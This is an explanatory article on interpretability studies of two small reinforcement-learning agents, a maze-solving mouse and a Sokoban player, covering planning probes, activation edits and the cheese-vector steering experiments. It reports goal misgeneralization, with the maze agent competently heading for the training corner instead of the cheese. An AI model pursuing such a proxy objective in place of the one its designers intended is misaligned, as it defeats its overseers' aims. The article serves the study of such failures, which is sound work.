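# Heuristics, plans and goals in two reinforcement learning agents: the maze solver and the Sokoban player

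## What are the two agents, and what would count as planning?

The maze agent and the Sokoban agent are small neural networks that learned to play grid games by reinforcement learning, which means training by reward. The maze agent steers a mouse to a piece of cheese, and the Sokoban agent pushes boxes onto marked squares. Neither has a practical use, and both are tiny compared with current AI systems. Their small size is a good part of their appeal, because researchers can follow every move, record every number inside the network and change some of those numbers to see what happens.

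People cite the two agents on opposite sides of a dispute about what reward teaches a network. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the maze agent with the cheese always at the top right, and it often heads for that corner even when the cheese is elsewhere, which looks like habit. The design of the Sokoban agent comes from DeepMind, where Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, argued that it behaves much as a planner would. Researchers who later looked inside such networks reported that they contain a plan and that the agent acts on it. Comparing the two agents makes it easy to confuse how an agent works out its route with what the route is for, but these are separate questions, since an agent could plan well towards the wrong place or reach the right place by rote.

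### Learning from reward alone

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each step and adjusts its weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The policy network maps the agent's observations to probabilities over its next action. Both agents learned by an actor-critic method, in which a second output, the critic, estimates the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones discounted. In the version that Guez and colleagues describe, each update changes the log-probability of the action taken in proportion to (g − v), where g is the return the agent obtained and v is the critic's estimate, so an action becomes more likely when its return is higher than estimated.

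"Model-free" means that the designers gave the agent no explicit model of its environment that it could consult to see where a move would lead. MuZero, a well-known model-based system, has such a model and runs a tree search over it before each move. A model-free agent has only its weights. The Sokoban agent provided a concrete case for asking whether training can still produce something in those weights that functions as a planner.

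### The two games

The maze game belongs to Procgen, a suite of arcade-like games with procedurally generated levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the player as a mouse that moves up, down, left or right to find a single piece of cheese, in mazes from 3×3 to 25×25. Kruskal's algorithm lays out the walls by treating each cell as a node and, as *Performative Thinking?* (2025) explains, removing walls at random between unconnected regions. Every cell ends up reachable and no path loops, so exactly one shortest route joins any two cells. At a junction only one branch leads to the cheese, but the mouse can turn round, so a wrong turn only wastes time. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of +10 and ends the episode.

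Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen networks, changing only where the cheese lies during training. For network n, they placed it on a random free tile among the top-right n×n squares. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies the network with n = 5, and "the maze agent" usually means that one.

Sokoban is a puzzle about a warehouse keeper. The player walks around a walled board and pushes boxes by walking into them, and the task is to get every box onto a target square. The player cannot pull a box, or push one that has a wall or another box on its far side. Some mistakes are therefore permanent. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and unless the corner is a target, the level is lost, even if the player has a hundred steps left. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means that in general it is among the hardest problems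 a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the puzzle.

The Sokoban agent receives a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, and it loses 1 whenever it pushes a box off a target. Each step also carries a small penalty. Guez and colleagues set it at 0.01, while Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, set it at 0.1. The larger penalty fits the returns they report. A solved level with four boxes earns 14 before penalties, and their agent averages about 10.5 on levels that it nearly always solves. The difference of 3.5 corresponds to about 35 steps at 0.1 each.

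The levels come from Boxoban, a collection that Guez and colleagues generated and released. Each level is a 10×10 board with walls all round the edge, four boxes and four targets. There are three grades of difficulty:

- The *unfiltered* levels come straight from the generator. Taufeeque and colleagues trained on 900,000 of them.
- For the *medium* set, Guez and colleagues took a small version of their Sokoban network, wiped its memory at every step, and kept freshly generated levels that it failed in ten attempts. This handicapped network still solved about 95% of the unfiltered levels.
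- For the *hard* set, they trained a larger network on the two easier grades until it solved about 85% of levels, then kept 3,332 medium-type levels that it failed ten times.

The grades measure difficulty for neural networks, and a "medium" level is one that is too hard for a small network with no memory between moves. The unfiltered set also contains an occasional very hard level. After training, Taufeeque and colleagues' agent solved 99.3% of unfiltered test levels and 76.6% of medium ones.

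### The two networks

Both networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small filter over a grid and, at each position, computes one number from the few numbers around it, using the same weights everywhere. The grid of results from one filter is called a channel. A channel keeps the layout of its input, so a number in its upper left corresponds to the upper left of the picture. This makes these networks comparatively easy to interpret.

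The maze agent is a neural network with about 3.5 million parameters. It passes a 64×64 colour image of the maze once through 15 convolutional layers. Roughly halfway through, the image has become 128 channels of 16×16 numbers each, or 32,768 activations. That is coarser than the 25×25 grid on which the game runs, so each activation covers a patch somewhat larger than a maze square. Because the network is feedforward, it computes each action from the current image alone, and the same image always produces the same action probabilities, whatever the mouse did before. If it works out a route at all, it has to do so from scratch at every step.

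The Sokoban agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a recurrent layer: it carries a memory from one step to the next, and learned gates control how much of the old memory to erase, what to write and what to pass on. In an ordinary LSTM the memory is a flat list of numbers. A ConvLSTM lays it out as a stack of grids and computes the gates by convolution, so that each square of the board has its own small memory, which the layer updates from that square and its neighbours. Under the name DRC(D,N), D is the number of ConvLSTM layers and N the number of times the whole stack runs before the agent moves. Each run is a tick. With iₜ for the encoded picture of the board at step t, and s for the memory, the computation for one move is

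sₜ,₀ = sₜ₋₁  
sₜ,ₙ = f(iₜ, sₜ,ₙ₋₁) for n = 1, …, N  
sₜ = sₜ,ₙ at n = N

where f is one pass through the stack. The first line is the memory: the ticks for this move begin where the ticks for the last move ended. The DRC(3,3) has three layers and three ticks, and the output of the top layer feeds back into the bottom layer at the next tick. A signal can therefore pass through nine layers in sequence before each move, and through nine more before the next.

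A 3×3 filter carries information only one square in each direction, which is slow when a box at one end of the board has to reach a target at the other. Guez and colleagues added a shortcut called pool-and-inject. After each tick, the network takes the average and maximum of every channel over the whole board, mixes them with learned weights, and feeds the result to every square as extra input at the next tick, so each square gets some information about the whole board. At the end, an ordinary fully connected layer flattens the grids and produces the action probabilities and the critic's estimate.

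| | Maze agent | Sokoban agent, DRC(3,3) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.5 million | 1.29 million |
| Input | 64×64 colour image | 10×10 colour image, one pixel per square |
| Sequential layers per move | 15 convolutional | 9 ConvLSTM, after a two-layer encoder |
| Memory between moves | none | 192 numbers per square of the board |
| Grid inside the network | 16×16 at midpoint, coarser than the maze | same size as the board throughout |
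| Actions | four moves, or stay put | four moves |
| Training | 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes | 2 billion steps on 900,000 levels |

The right-hand column describes the network of Taufeeque and colleagues. A second DRC(3,3) is just as important in this literature. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained theirs for 250 million steps on a symbolic 8×8 board without the outer wall. The two networks share a design but differ in weights, input and length of training, so a finding that appears in both is some evidence that it comes from the design rather than from chance in one training run.

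The maze agent is the larger network, with nearly three times as many parameters and more layers in sequence per move. The Sokoban agent's advantages are that it can continue a computation from one move to the next and that its memory lines up with the board square by square. The games also differ, and nobody chose the two networks as a matched pair, so a difference in what they learned could have several causes.

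### Heuristics, plans, search and goals

A heuristic here is a rule that picks an action from features of the present situation without representing the later moves that action leads to. (In classical search, the word means an estimate of how far a position is from being solved.) A plan is a sequence of future actions that the agent represents. Two small Sokoban levels show the difference. P is the player, B a box, T its target and # a wall.

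```
   Level 1        Level 2

   #######        #######
   #     #        #  #  #
   #P B T#        #PB #T#
   #     #        #     #
   #     #        #     #
   #######        #######
```

An agent could follow the heuristic "approach the box from the side away from the target, and keep going". On Level 1 it chooses *right*, and three moves right solve the level. An agent with the plan *right, right, right* also begins with *right*, so an observer could not tell the two apart. On Level 2 the heuristic again chooses *right*, which sends the box into a corner with walls above it and to its right, where no later push can free it. The planner begins with *up*. It walks round above the box, pushes it down one row, along the open row to the right-hand wall, and then up onto the target. This takes eleven moves, and the first brings the player no nearer to the box or the target.

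A better heuristic would get the agent through Level 2. The rule "never push a box into a corner that is not a target" would prevent the fatal push, though the agent would still need a rule for getting round the obstacle. Many more rules could be added in the same way, one for each trap. Bush and colleagues raise this concern when they ask whether the DRC plans or owes its good play to "complex learned heuristics". Success on more levels makes the heuristic explanation less plausible but never quite rules it out.

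Search requires more than having a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues define it as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. An agent that searched Level 2 would represent both the push to the right and the detour, and would reject the push because it ends badly. An agent could have a plan without searching, for instance by drafting one route and repairing it piece by piece without ever considering an alternative route.

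"Goal-directed" is about something else, namely whether behaviour is organised around an outcome and adapts to reach it when circumstances change. Langosco and colleagues turn this into a comparison of two explanations. Take a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did. On the "agent" explanation something was optimising one of many possible rewards R, and τ has probability

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

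where η_agt gives each reward its prior weight. On the "device" explanation a fixed policy d produced τ with no reward in view, and p_dev(τ) is the corresponding sum over policies. Behaviour counts as goal-directed if the agent explanation gives it the higher probability on average.

Langosco and colleagues tried this on a small gridworld. One policy had learned to walk to a goal at a fixed spot, and kept walking there after the goal had moved. The negative log-probability of its behaviour was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation (lower is better), so the method classed it as an agent with near certainty. Another policy had memorised a single path and moved at random when it started elsewhere. Its scores were 72 and 69 respectively, and the method gave it only about a 7% chance of being an agent. The first policy is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which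 a policy competently pursues, in new conditions, something other than what the reward was meant to teach. The sums soon become intractable in larger environments, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge, and a sensible prior over goals is hard to write down, so the method is more useful as a definition than as a test to run on the maze agent. It also doesn't measure how the policy found its way, so a policy with no plan of any kind can pass.

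### Three ways to test for planning

Guez and colleagues also wanted a test of planning that didn't depend on mechanism. Many textbook definitions require an agent to deliberate with an explicit model, which automatically excludes model-free agents. They questioned this requirement by asking whether a deep network that had learned to copy a model-based planner almost perfectly should be denied the label of planning. They looked instead for three abilities a planner should have: coping with a vast range of new situations, learning from relatively little data, and doing better with more time to think. Their DRC had all three.

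The difficulty is that a sufficiently rich set of rules might meet them too, and two groups have since published tests that look inside the network. Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it satisfies three conditions:

1. It forms plans, meaning sequences of potential future actions.
2. It evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

This keeps most of the usual definition and drops the explicit model. The agent must predict consequences somehow, and the conditions leave open how.

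Taufeeque and colleagues ask whether the network has a *causally represented plan*, which must meet two requirements. Let zₜ be the network's current state, sₖ a possible situation at a later step k, aₖ the action the agent takes there, and m a simple model such as logistic regression. First, m must predict the agent's later actions from zₜ and sₖ, so that aₖ ≈ m(zₜ, sₖ) on average over the coming steps. Second, the plan must cause the actions, so if a researcher edits zₜ to make m read out a different plan, the agent must follow the edited plan. The formula includes sₖ because such a plan need not list actions in the order they happen. It can be more like a board with arrows on it, where the arrow on a square shows the direction in which a box will leave that square, whenever that happens.

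Bush and colleagues' requirements that an agent form a plan and act on it correspond roughly to Taufeeque and colleagues' requirements of prediction and causality. Bush and colleagues also require the agent to evaluate its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues leave evaluation out of their definition of a causally represented plan because they assign it to search, which they treat separately. An agent that wrote one set of arrows on Level 1 and followed them, whether or not they were good, would pass Taufeeque and colleagues' test but fail Bush and colleagues'. Saying that the network has a plan is therefore a weaker claim than saying that it plans, and evidence for the first does not fully establish the second.

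### Reading a network and editing it

Both inside tests need a way to find out what a network represents. The usual tool is the linear probe, a linear model trained to predict a chosen feature from the network's activations. Bush and colleagues let the agent play many levels to the end, then label every square at every step with the direction in which the next box left it, or "never" if no box left it again. The probe receives one layer's 32 activations at that square. For each label k, it computes a score, lₖ = wₖ · g, where g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of learned weights, and it picks the label with the highest score. With five labels, the probe has 160 weights.

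The probe is small because a large one might work out the level's solution itself, and its success would then reflect the probe's computation rather than the agent's. Bush and colleagues also train the same kind of probe on the raw picture of the board. If that probe did as well, the activations would have added nothing. They score their probes by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, because most squares never have a box on them and a probe that always predicted "never" would have high accuracy.

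Even a very good probe leaves a gap. That information is present in a network does not mean the network uses it. On Level 2 the walls largely dictate which way the box must go, so activations that describe the walls may also allow a probe to predict the push, even if no later layer draws on them for that purpose. To close the gap researchers intervene: they edit the activations while the agent is playing and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Bush and colleagues add the probe's own weights to the activations at a chosen square, g′ = g + wₖ, which pushes the network towards representing label k there. Taufeeque and colleagues make the smallest change that lifts the probe's score to a set level α:

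h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

Here h is the original list of activations and p is the probe's weights. An α that is too low has no effect, and one that is too high makes the agent move at random, which changes its behaviour but isn't evidence for anything. Bush and colleagues guard against mistaking this for success by repeating their edits with random vectors of similar size.

Researchers can also intervene on an agent without using probes. Mini and colleagues found channels in the maze agent by eye and set their activations by hand, and in other experiments replaced them with activations recorded in a different maze. The logic is the same as with probes, but what an edit can establish depends on what the edited activations represent. If changing an activation moves the agent towards a new place, that activation has a causal role in steering. It may still represent a destination or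 just a tendency to move right, and neither is a plan. To support a claim about planning, the edit has to change activations that represent moves the agent would make later, and those moves have to change accordingly.

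## What does the maze agent pursue when the cheese is moved?

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a way to produce goal misgeneralization on purpose. He suggested training an agent to navigate to a target that was always in the same part of the level, then testing it with the target somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues turned the proposal into the experiment that made the maze agent known. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which traces the idea to Hubinger, uses a rebuilt version of the maze to test training methods that reduce the failure.

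### The original experiment

In the ordinary Procgen maze, the cheese is placed at random. For training, Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner. The walls still differed from level to level, so a network could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. After training, they let the cheese appear anywhere, and the mouse ignored it and went to the upper right corner.

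The mouse kept its skill at getting through unfamiliar mazes but used it to reach the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues would call it a failure of capability if the mouse had got stuck or wandered about. They call the reward that the designers had in mind the intended objective, and the reward that the agent's behaviour appears to optimise the behavioural objective. The two coincided exactly during training, because the mouse always reached the corner and the cheese on the same step, for the same +10. Training on more of these levels cannot favour one objective over the other, so the outcome depends on which is easier for the network to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect the substitute objective to be easier usually, either because it relies on simpler features or because it gives more frequent feedback.

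This ambiguity can also arise between color and shape. In a second maze experiment, an agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random spot, then offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem). Reaching the yellow object and reaching the line had earned the same reward in training, so we can't tell from the reward alone which goal was the mistaken one.

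Placing the cheese in a larger region during training weakens the agent's habit of going to the corner, but only gradually as the region grows. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of networks with cheese regions of increasing size. Networks trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

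The maze agent with the 5×5 region was trained on mazes with the cheese in the top right 5×5 squares. Walking to the corner square is not enough to earn the reward, because the cheese may lie four squares to the left or four squares down, and the mouse must touch it. So the network must have learned something about cheese, but it need not have learned to look for cheese everywhere. The rule "head up and to the right until the cheese is close, then go to it" would earn the full reward on practically every training level, so training would put almost no pressure on the network to replace it. The rule goes wrong only when the cheese is far from the corner, and then only some of the time.

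### Where the routes part

Mini and colleagues set out to find when this network goes for the cheese. Many mazes are useless for the purpose, because the cheese lies on the way to the corner and the mouse has nothing to choose between. They therefore looked at mazes with a decision square, which is the square where the route to the cheese and the route to the top-right corner part. In this small example M is the mouse, C the cheese, X the corner and D the decision square:

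```
   ###########
   #        X#
   ### ##### #
   #  D  #   #
   # ### ### #
   #M#C  #   #
   ###########
```

From D the mouse goes up for the corner and right for the cheese.

The researchers drew 10,000 mazes at random and ran the network once in each. They kept only the mazes that had a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split, and in which the cheese lay outside the top-right 5×5 block, where it had always been in training. In the 5,239 remaining runs, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, which fits poorly with the maze agent's reputation for acting out of habit.

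To find out what separates the successes from the failures, Mini and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a weighted sum of features:

P(reaches cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature of the maze, each w is a weight fitted to the data, and b is a constant. Their version was ℓ₁-regularised, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and tends to push the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. They repeated the procedure ten times, each time fitting the weights on a random 80% of the mazes and measuring accuracy on the other 20%.

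They started with eleven candidate features. Ten were distances between the decision square, the cheese and the corner, measured either in a straight line (Euclidean distance) or in steps along the route. Six of the eleven, each used alone, predicted better than always guessing "reaches cheese". But several of the six measure almost the same thing, such as the distances from the cheese to the corner square and to the 5×5 block. When features overlap that much, a regression can shift weight between them almost arbitrarily, and a weight may even change sign. So they fitted all six together on 2,000 random splits of the data and kept the three whose weights never changed sign.

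| Feature | Accuracy using it alone | Accuracy using only the other two | Weight with all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, cheese to top-right square | 77.3% | 75.9% | −1.405 |
| Steps, decision square to cheese | 75.4% | 81.9% | −0.577 |
| Straight-line distance, decision square to cheese | 76.1% | 81.7% | −0.516 |

All three weights are negative, so the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese is far from the corner or the fork. Accuracy with all three features was 82.4%.

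Always guessing "reaches cheese" would be wrong in 28.6% of the 5,239 mazes, or about 1,500. Using the three distances raises accuracy by 11 percentage points to 82.4%, which leaves about 920 errors, roughly 580 (38%) fewer. All six features together reached 84.1%, which would remove only about 90 more. It's hard to know how many of the remaining errors any regression could remove, because the mouse's moves are drawn at random from the probabilities the network outputs. Two runs in the same maze can therefore end differently, and no feature of the maze could predict how each will end.

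### Why straight-line distance is strange

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes the best possible policy for its version of the game as following a shortest path from the mouse to the cheese. That policy does not depend on how far apart the two look in the picture. In the example above, the cheese is two squares directly below the decision square, but there is a wall between them and the shortest path takes six steps. A route planner would treat this cheese the same as cheese six steps away down a straight corridor.

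An agent that planned to maximize the training reward would go to the cheese every time, however far away it was. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so cheese k steps away is worth 10 × 0.999ᵏ. That is about 9.94 at six steps and 9.61 at forty, while the corner is worth nothing.

Since the mouse doesn't do that, a defender of route planning has to give it a second goal. Suppose that it values the cheese at V_c and the corner at V_k, and that it discounts both. With the cheese a steps away and the corner b steps away, it should choose the cheese when

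V_c · γᵃ > V_k · γᵇ, or equivalently a − b < ln(V_c / V_k) / ln(1/γ).

Step counts now matter, as they did in the regression, but straight-line distance still doesn't enter into the choice. The effect of step count is also small. With γ = 0.999, a mouse that valued the cheese just 5% more than the corner would choose the cheese unless it was about 49 or more steps farther away. For ordinary differences in route length to have a strong effect, the two values would have to be almost equal, or the network would have to discount much more steeply than its training did.

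Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese helps predict the outcome even after the regression controls for the number of steps. They concluded that visual closeness to the cheese triggers the agent to pursue it. A convolutional network that takes in the maze as an image could easily work this way, since things that are close together in the image are also close together in its activation grids, whatever walls lie between them.

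The evidence that straight-line distance has an effect of its own is thin, however. Straight-line distance and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, so there are few mazes where they differ much. Removing straight-line distance lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, or about 37 of 5,239 runs. The regression also controls for steps only linearly. If the true effect of steps levels off at long distances, straight-line distance could pick up part of that curve without having any influence of its own. In their appendix, Mini and colleagues are also more cautious about straight-line distance than about the number of steps.

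The researchers had further evidence that the number of steps to the cheese affects whether the mouse goes for it. The outcome of a run could be misleading, since a longer route gives the mouse more chances to stray even if it set out for the cheese. But they also directly compared the network's action probabilities in two mazes that had the same straight-line distances and differed only in the length of the route to the cheese. The network was far less likely to go for the cheese when the route was longer.

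The strongest evidence that the look of the maze matters is the effect of the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, in the first row of the table. Leaving it out lowers accuracy by 6.5 points, far more than leaving out either of the other features. A planner that preferred cheese near the corner should measure distance in steps, but distance in steps predicts worse on its own, with 73.2% accuracy against 77.3% for straight-line distance. Straight-line distance makes sense as a measure of how much a maze resembles the training mazes, where the cheese was never far from the corner.

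### Networks trained on other regions

Mini and colleagues ran the same three-feature regression on other networks from the series, using about 550 mazes for each. They left out the networks trained with 1×1 and 2×2 regions because these did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 block. The description "ignores the cheese and goes to the corner" fits those two networks much better than it fits the maze agent.

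In all thirteen networks with regions from 3×3 to 15×15, the chance of success fell with more steps to the cheese and with a greater straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. Even the network with the 15×15 region had a clearly negative weight on distance from the corner (−1.726), although a region that size covers the whole of many mazes. The third feature, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, was less consistent. Its weight was negative in nine networks, exactly zero in three and positive in one. Some of this variation must be noise, because there were so few mazes per network. When Mini and colleagues repeated the fit for the maze agent on the smaller sample, this feature had about twice the weight of the step count, whereas on the full sample the two were about equal. Still, this effect alone is weak support for a general claim about such networks.

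### A bundle of cues or several goals?

These results can be read in two ways. The first is that the network has learned a set of cues. During training, certain things in the picture (cheese close by, cheese towards the upper right, an open passage leading up) usually accompanied moves that led to reward, so those moves became more likely. On this reading, the network needn't represent any place as a destination. Mini and colleagues prefer the second reading, that the network pursues several goals, including the cheese and the corner, and the context determines which is active.

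If the network relies on cues, its behaviour should degrade as mazes look less like the training mazes, features irrelevant to the route should affect it, and the mouse should sometimes stop where the cues run out or cancel. If the network has goals, the mouse should take any detour the walls require whenever the context favours the cheese, even a detour that first leads away from it. It should also be possible to change where the mouse is heading without damaging its ability to get through mazes. *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, a questionnaire from before the results came out, asks readers for the probability of this kind of separation. It also lets them assign a probability to the agent having neither "contextually activated goals" nor the other proposed structure, but "something else weirder".

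The regression fits both readings equally well. A weight in the formula could measure how strong a cue is, or how much a feature helps to switch on the cheese goal, and the formula would make the same prediction for every maze. Mini and colleagues argue that if features of the maze predict the mouse's choice, then the choice depends on context and isn't random. They are right, and this dependence on context is also evidence against any account with a single fixed destination, but it fits a bundle of cues just as well as a cheese goal.

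Looking for persistence, which is often a good sign of a goal in people and animals, would not help either. The maze agent has no memory, so the current picture must reactivate any cheese goal it has at every step. The active goal may also change as the mouse's distance from the cheese changes. In one maze where Mini and colleagues mapped the action probabilities at every open square, the mouse would go to the cheese from nearby squares and towards the upper right from the rest. An agent with two goals could behave like this, and so could one that followed the rule "head up and to the right until the cheese is close".

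Some mazes fit the goal reading less well. Mini and colleagues note that the mouse sometimes reaches neither the cheese nor the corner. In one of their examples it settles towards the bottom right, and in another it follows a path towards the top right but stops short. The regression records only whether the mouse got the cheese, so it groups these runs with those that end in the corner. The 28.6% of runs without cheese therefore shouldn't all count as pursuit of the corner. These endings would be easy to explain if the mouse were following cues that stop partway along its route. Explaining them with goals would require either adding a third goal or replacing the "corner" goal with a vaguer one, such as a pull up and to the right.

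The mouse's success rate is harder for the cue reading to explain. In the example maze, a mouse that only moved towards the cheese would press against the wall to its right and never leave its starting square. The maze agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of mazes with a fork, so it must also have some way of dealing with walls. One can always add cues about walls and passages, as one could always add rules to the Sokoban heuristic, but the combined cues then begin to do much of what a goal and a route-finder would do together.

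Langosco and colleagues faced a similar choice between two descriptions in CoinRun, another Procgen game, where the agent had learned to run to the right-hand end of the level whether or not the coin was there. The agent could have been heading for the end wall or just moving right. To distinguish between the two, they made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, which favoured "move right". A comparable test for the maze agent would be to make the network respond as if the cheese were somewhere else and see whether the mouse finds a sensible route there. Mini and colleagues could try this because they had found channels about halfway through the network that track the position of the cheese.

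## What inside the maze agent steers it?

The researchers found the cheese-tracking channels while following up an earlier result, that subtracting a certain pattern of activations made the mouse ignore cheese. Peli Grietzer, one of the team, went through the channels that this pattern affected. In channel 55 he saw positive numbers where the cheese was and negative numbers elsewhere. When the cheese moved left in the maze, the positive patch moved left in the channel. He then set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes. The mouse became slightly but reliably less likely to go for the cheese, and he noticed no other change in its behaviour.

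Mini and colleagues inspected the other channels by eye and found eleven of this kind among the 128 at this layer. Some such channels are to be expected, because the cheese is visible in the picture and a network that responds to it has to carry its location through the middle layers somehow. Tests are needed to show whether the later layers use these channels to decide where the mouse goes, and whether they take only the cheese's location from them.

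### Copying activations from another maze

Resampling tests both points. The researchers run the network on one maze, save the values of the eleven channels, and then run it on another maze with the saved values substituted into those channels. The remaining layers run as usual. If the later layers take only the cheese's location from these channels, copying values from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing, even though the walls differ. Copying from a maze with cheese somewhere else should make the mouse act as if its own cheese had moved there.

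Mini and colleagues did this in 200 mazes and checked the most probable action at the decision square. That action changed in 40% of cases when the other maze's cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. If the channels carried only the cheese's location, the second figure would be zero, so they also carry something else that affects behaviour, as the researchers acknowledge.

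The 40% is harder to judge because we shouldn't expect 100%. The new location may be down the same branch as the old one, in which case the best move at the fork stays the same. The mouse also often ignores real cheese. When the researchers copied activations from mazes with cheese in the bottom right corner, the mouse usually went to the top right, much as it often does when real cheese is far from that corner.

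A second measurement gave weaker support. For 30 mazes, the researchers compared the network's action probabilities at every open square before and after resampling, then did the same with eleven other randomly chosen channels.

| Channels replaced | Average change, cheese in the same place | Average change, cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

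As expected, replacing the tracking channels' activations with those from another maze changes the mouse's behaviour more when the cheese is in a different place in that maze, which isn't true of the other channels. But replacing them when the cheese is in the same place still produces 70% as much change as when it is in a random place, so much of the change has nothing to do with where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues had expected a clearer result. They suspect that they picked channels with a large effect on behaviour in general, and they point out that the average doesn't distinguish many trivial changes from a few important ones. A small shift in the probabilities at a fork can send the mouse somewhere else, while the same shift in a corridor may only slow it down.

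### Moving the target with one number

The next experiment made these channels well known. At every step, the researchers let the network process the picture as far as the midpoint, set one of the 32,768 activations there, in channel 55, to +5.5, and let the remaining layers run normally. Each activation covers a patch about one and a half squares wide, so the edit marks a small area rather than an exact square. When the edit works, the mouse walks to the marked area and ignores the real cheese.

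The positive number seems to be what steers the mouse. When Mini and colleagues also replaced all the other values in the channel with a smooth background, the mouse still went to the marked place about as readily. The main side effect was that the real cheese attracted it slightly less, presumably because the replacement had removed the positive patch there.

This comes close to the test that would distinguish a set of cues from a goal. The researchers supply a location but no route, and the mouse often finds its way there in a maze whose walls they haven't changed. Some later part of the network must therefore combine the location with the maze's layout, and it can do so for locations where the cheese never was in training. If that part is a set of cues about walls and passages, the cues have to work for many different targets.

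Editing activations steers the mouse reliably when the target is in the upper right of the maze, but much less reliably elsewhere. When a reader asked about the largest mazes, a member of the team guessed that editing about eleven activations would succeed 50% of the time for the top left corner and 14% for the bottom right, but nobody had tested this. The effect also depends on the channel. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, whereas channel 42 affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

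### How well does the edit work?

To measure this, Mini and colleagues used the *normalised path probability*. Only one shortest path leads from the start to any given square, because the maze has no loops. If that path has t steps, and the network gives the correct move at each step the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₜ, then

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

This is the geometric mean of the step probabilities. If a path has four steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the chance of walking it without a wrong move is their product, 0.324. The fourth root of 0.324 is about 0.754, so the path is as hard to walk as a four-step path where every step has probability 0.754. The product shrinks with every extra step, so taking the root makes it possible to compare near and far squares.

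The researchers removed the cheese from the mazes, aimed the edit at each open square in turn, and calculated P for the path to that square. On 13×13 mazes, the average P was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone. It rose to 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels with a smaller value of +1.0 in each.

It would be easy to read 0.647 as a success rate of about 65%, which it isn't. A mouse that made the right move with that probability at every step would rarely complete a long path without error:

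| Length of path | Chance of no wrong move at 0.647 per step | At 0.695 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 17.5% | 23.3% |
| 10 steps | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 20 steps | 0.02% | 0.07% |

To walk twenty steps without error half the time, the mouse would need a probability of about 0.966 of moving correctly at each step. But it can still arrive after standing still or stepping back and then forward again, so its chance of getting there eventually is higher than the table suggests. The average also hides a lot of variation between squares. If some are easy to reach and others nearly impossible, a single per-step figure doesn't describe either kind.

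The unedited network already gives high probabilities to squares on its usual route to the top right, so the edit doesn't account for all of the 0.647. Mini and colleagues therefore also divided the probability with the edit by the probability without it, using seven of the eleven channels in 100 mazes. The edit increased the probability of reaching squares at every distance from the path between the start and the top-right corner, but the absolute probability still fell as the target got farther from that path. So the edit attracts the mouse to the marked place but doesn't remove its habit of heading up and to the right.

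Moving the cheese itself to a square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network tracks cheese in other ways besides the eleven channels. This is probably true, but the edits may also have fallen short partly because a single large number is a crude imitation of the pattern that real cheese produces. Resampling copies real patterns, so one could separate the two explanations by resampling all eleven channels from a maze with cheese at a chosen square and comparing the result with that of moving the real cheese there.

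### Adding and subtracting whole patterns

The pattern that first led Grietzer to channel 55 is the *cheese vector*. To compute it, the researchers run the network twice on the same maze with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese and once without, and take the difference between the two sets of midpoint activations:

v = A(with cheese) − A(without cheese)

They then subtract v from the activations at every step. At the starting square, A(with cheese) − v exactly equals A(without cheese), so the network does what it would do in a maze with no cheese. Once the mouse has moved, its new position changes the activations, and the subtraction is no longer guaranteed to make sense.

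Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector usually made the mouse much less likely to move towards the cheese at the decision square. Mini and colleagues worried that they might simply be damaging the network, so they tried adding random numbers of similar size. This made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, whereas with the cheese vector subtracted it still made its way through the maze, usually towards the top right.

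*Adding* the vector, however, did not increase cheese-seeking. Grietzer suggested that the vector affects whether the network registers cheese at one place. If so, subtracting it would hide the cheese, while adding it would change little because the network already registers the cheese. Two other results fit this explanation. With the vector subtracted, the mouse often behaves exactly as it does when the cheese is absent, although in some mazes it doesn't. And a vector from one maze works in another only if the second maze's cheese is within about two squares of the same position.

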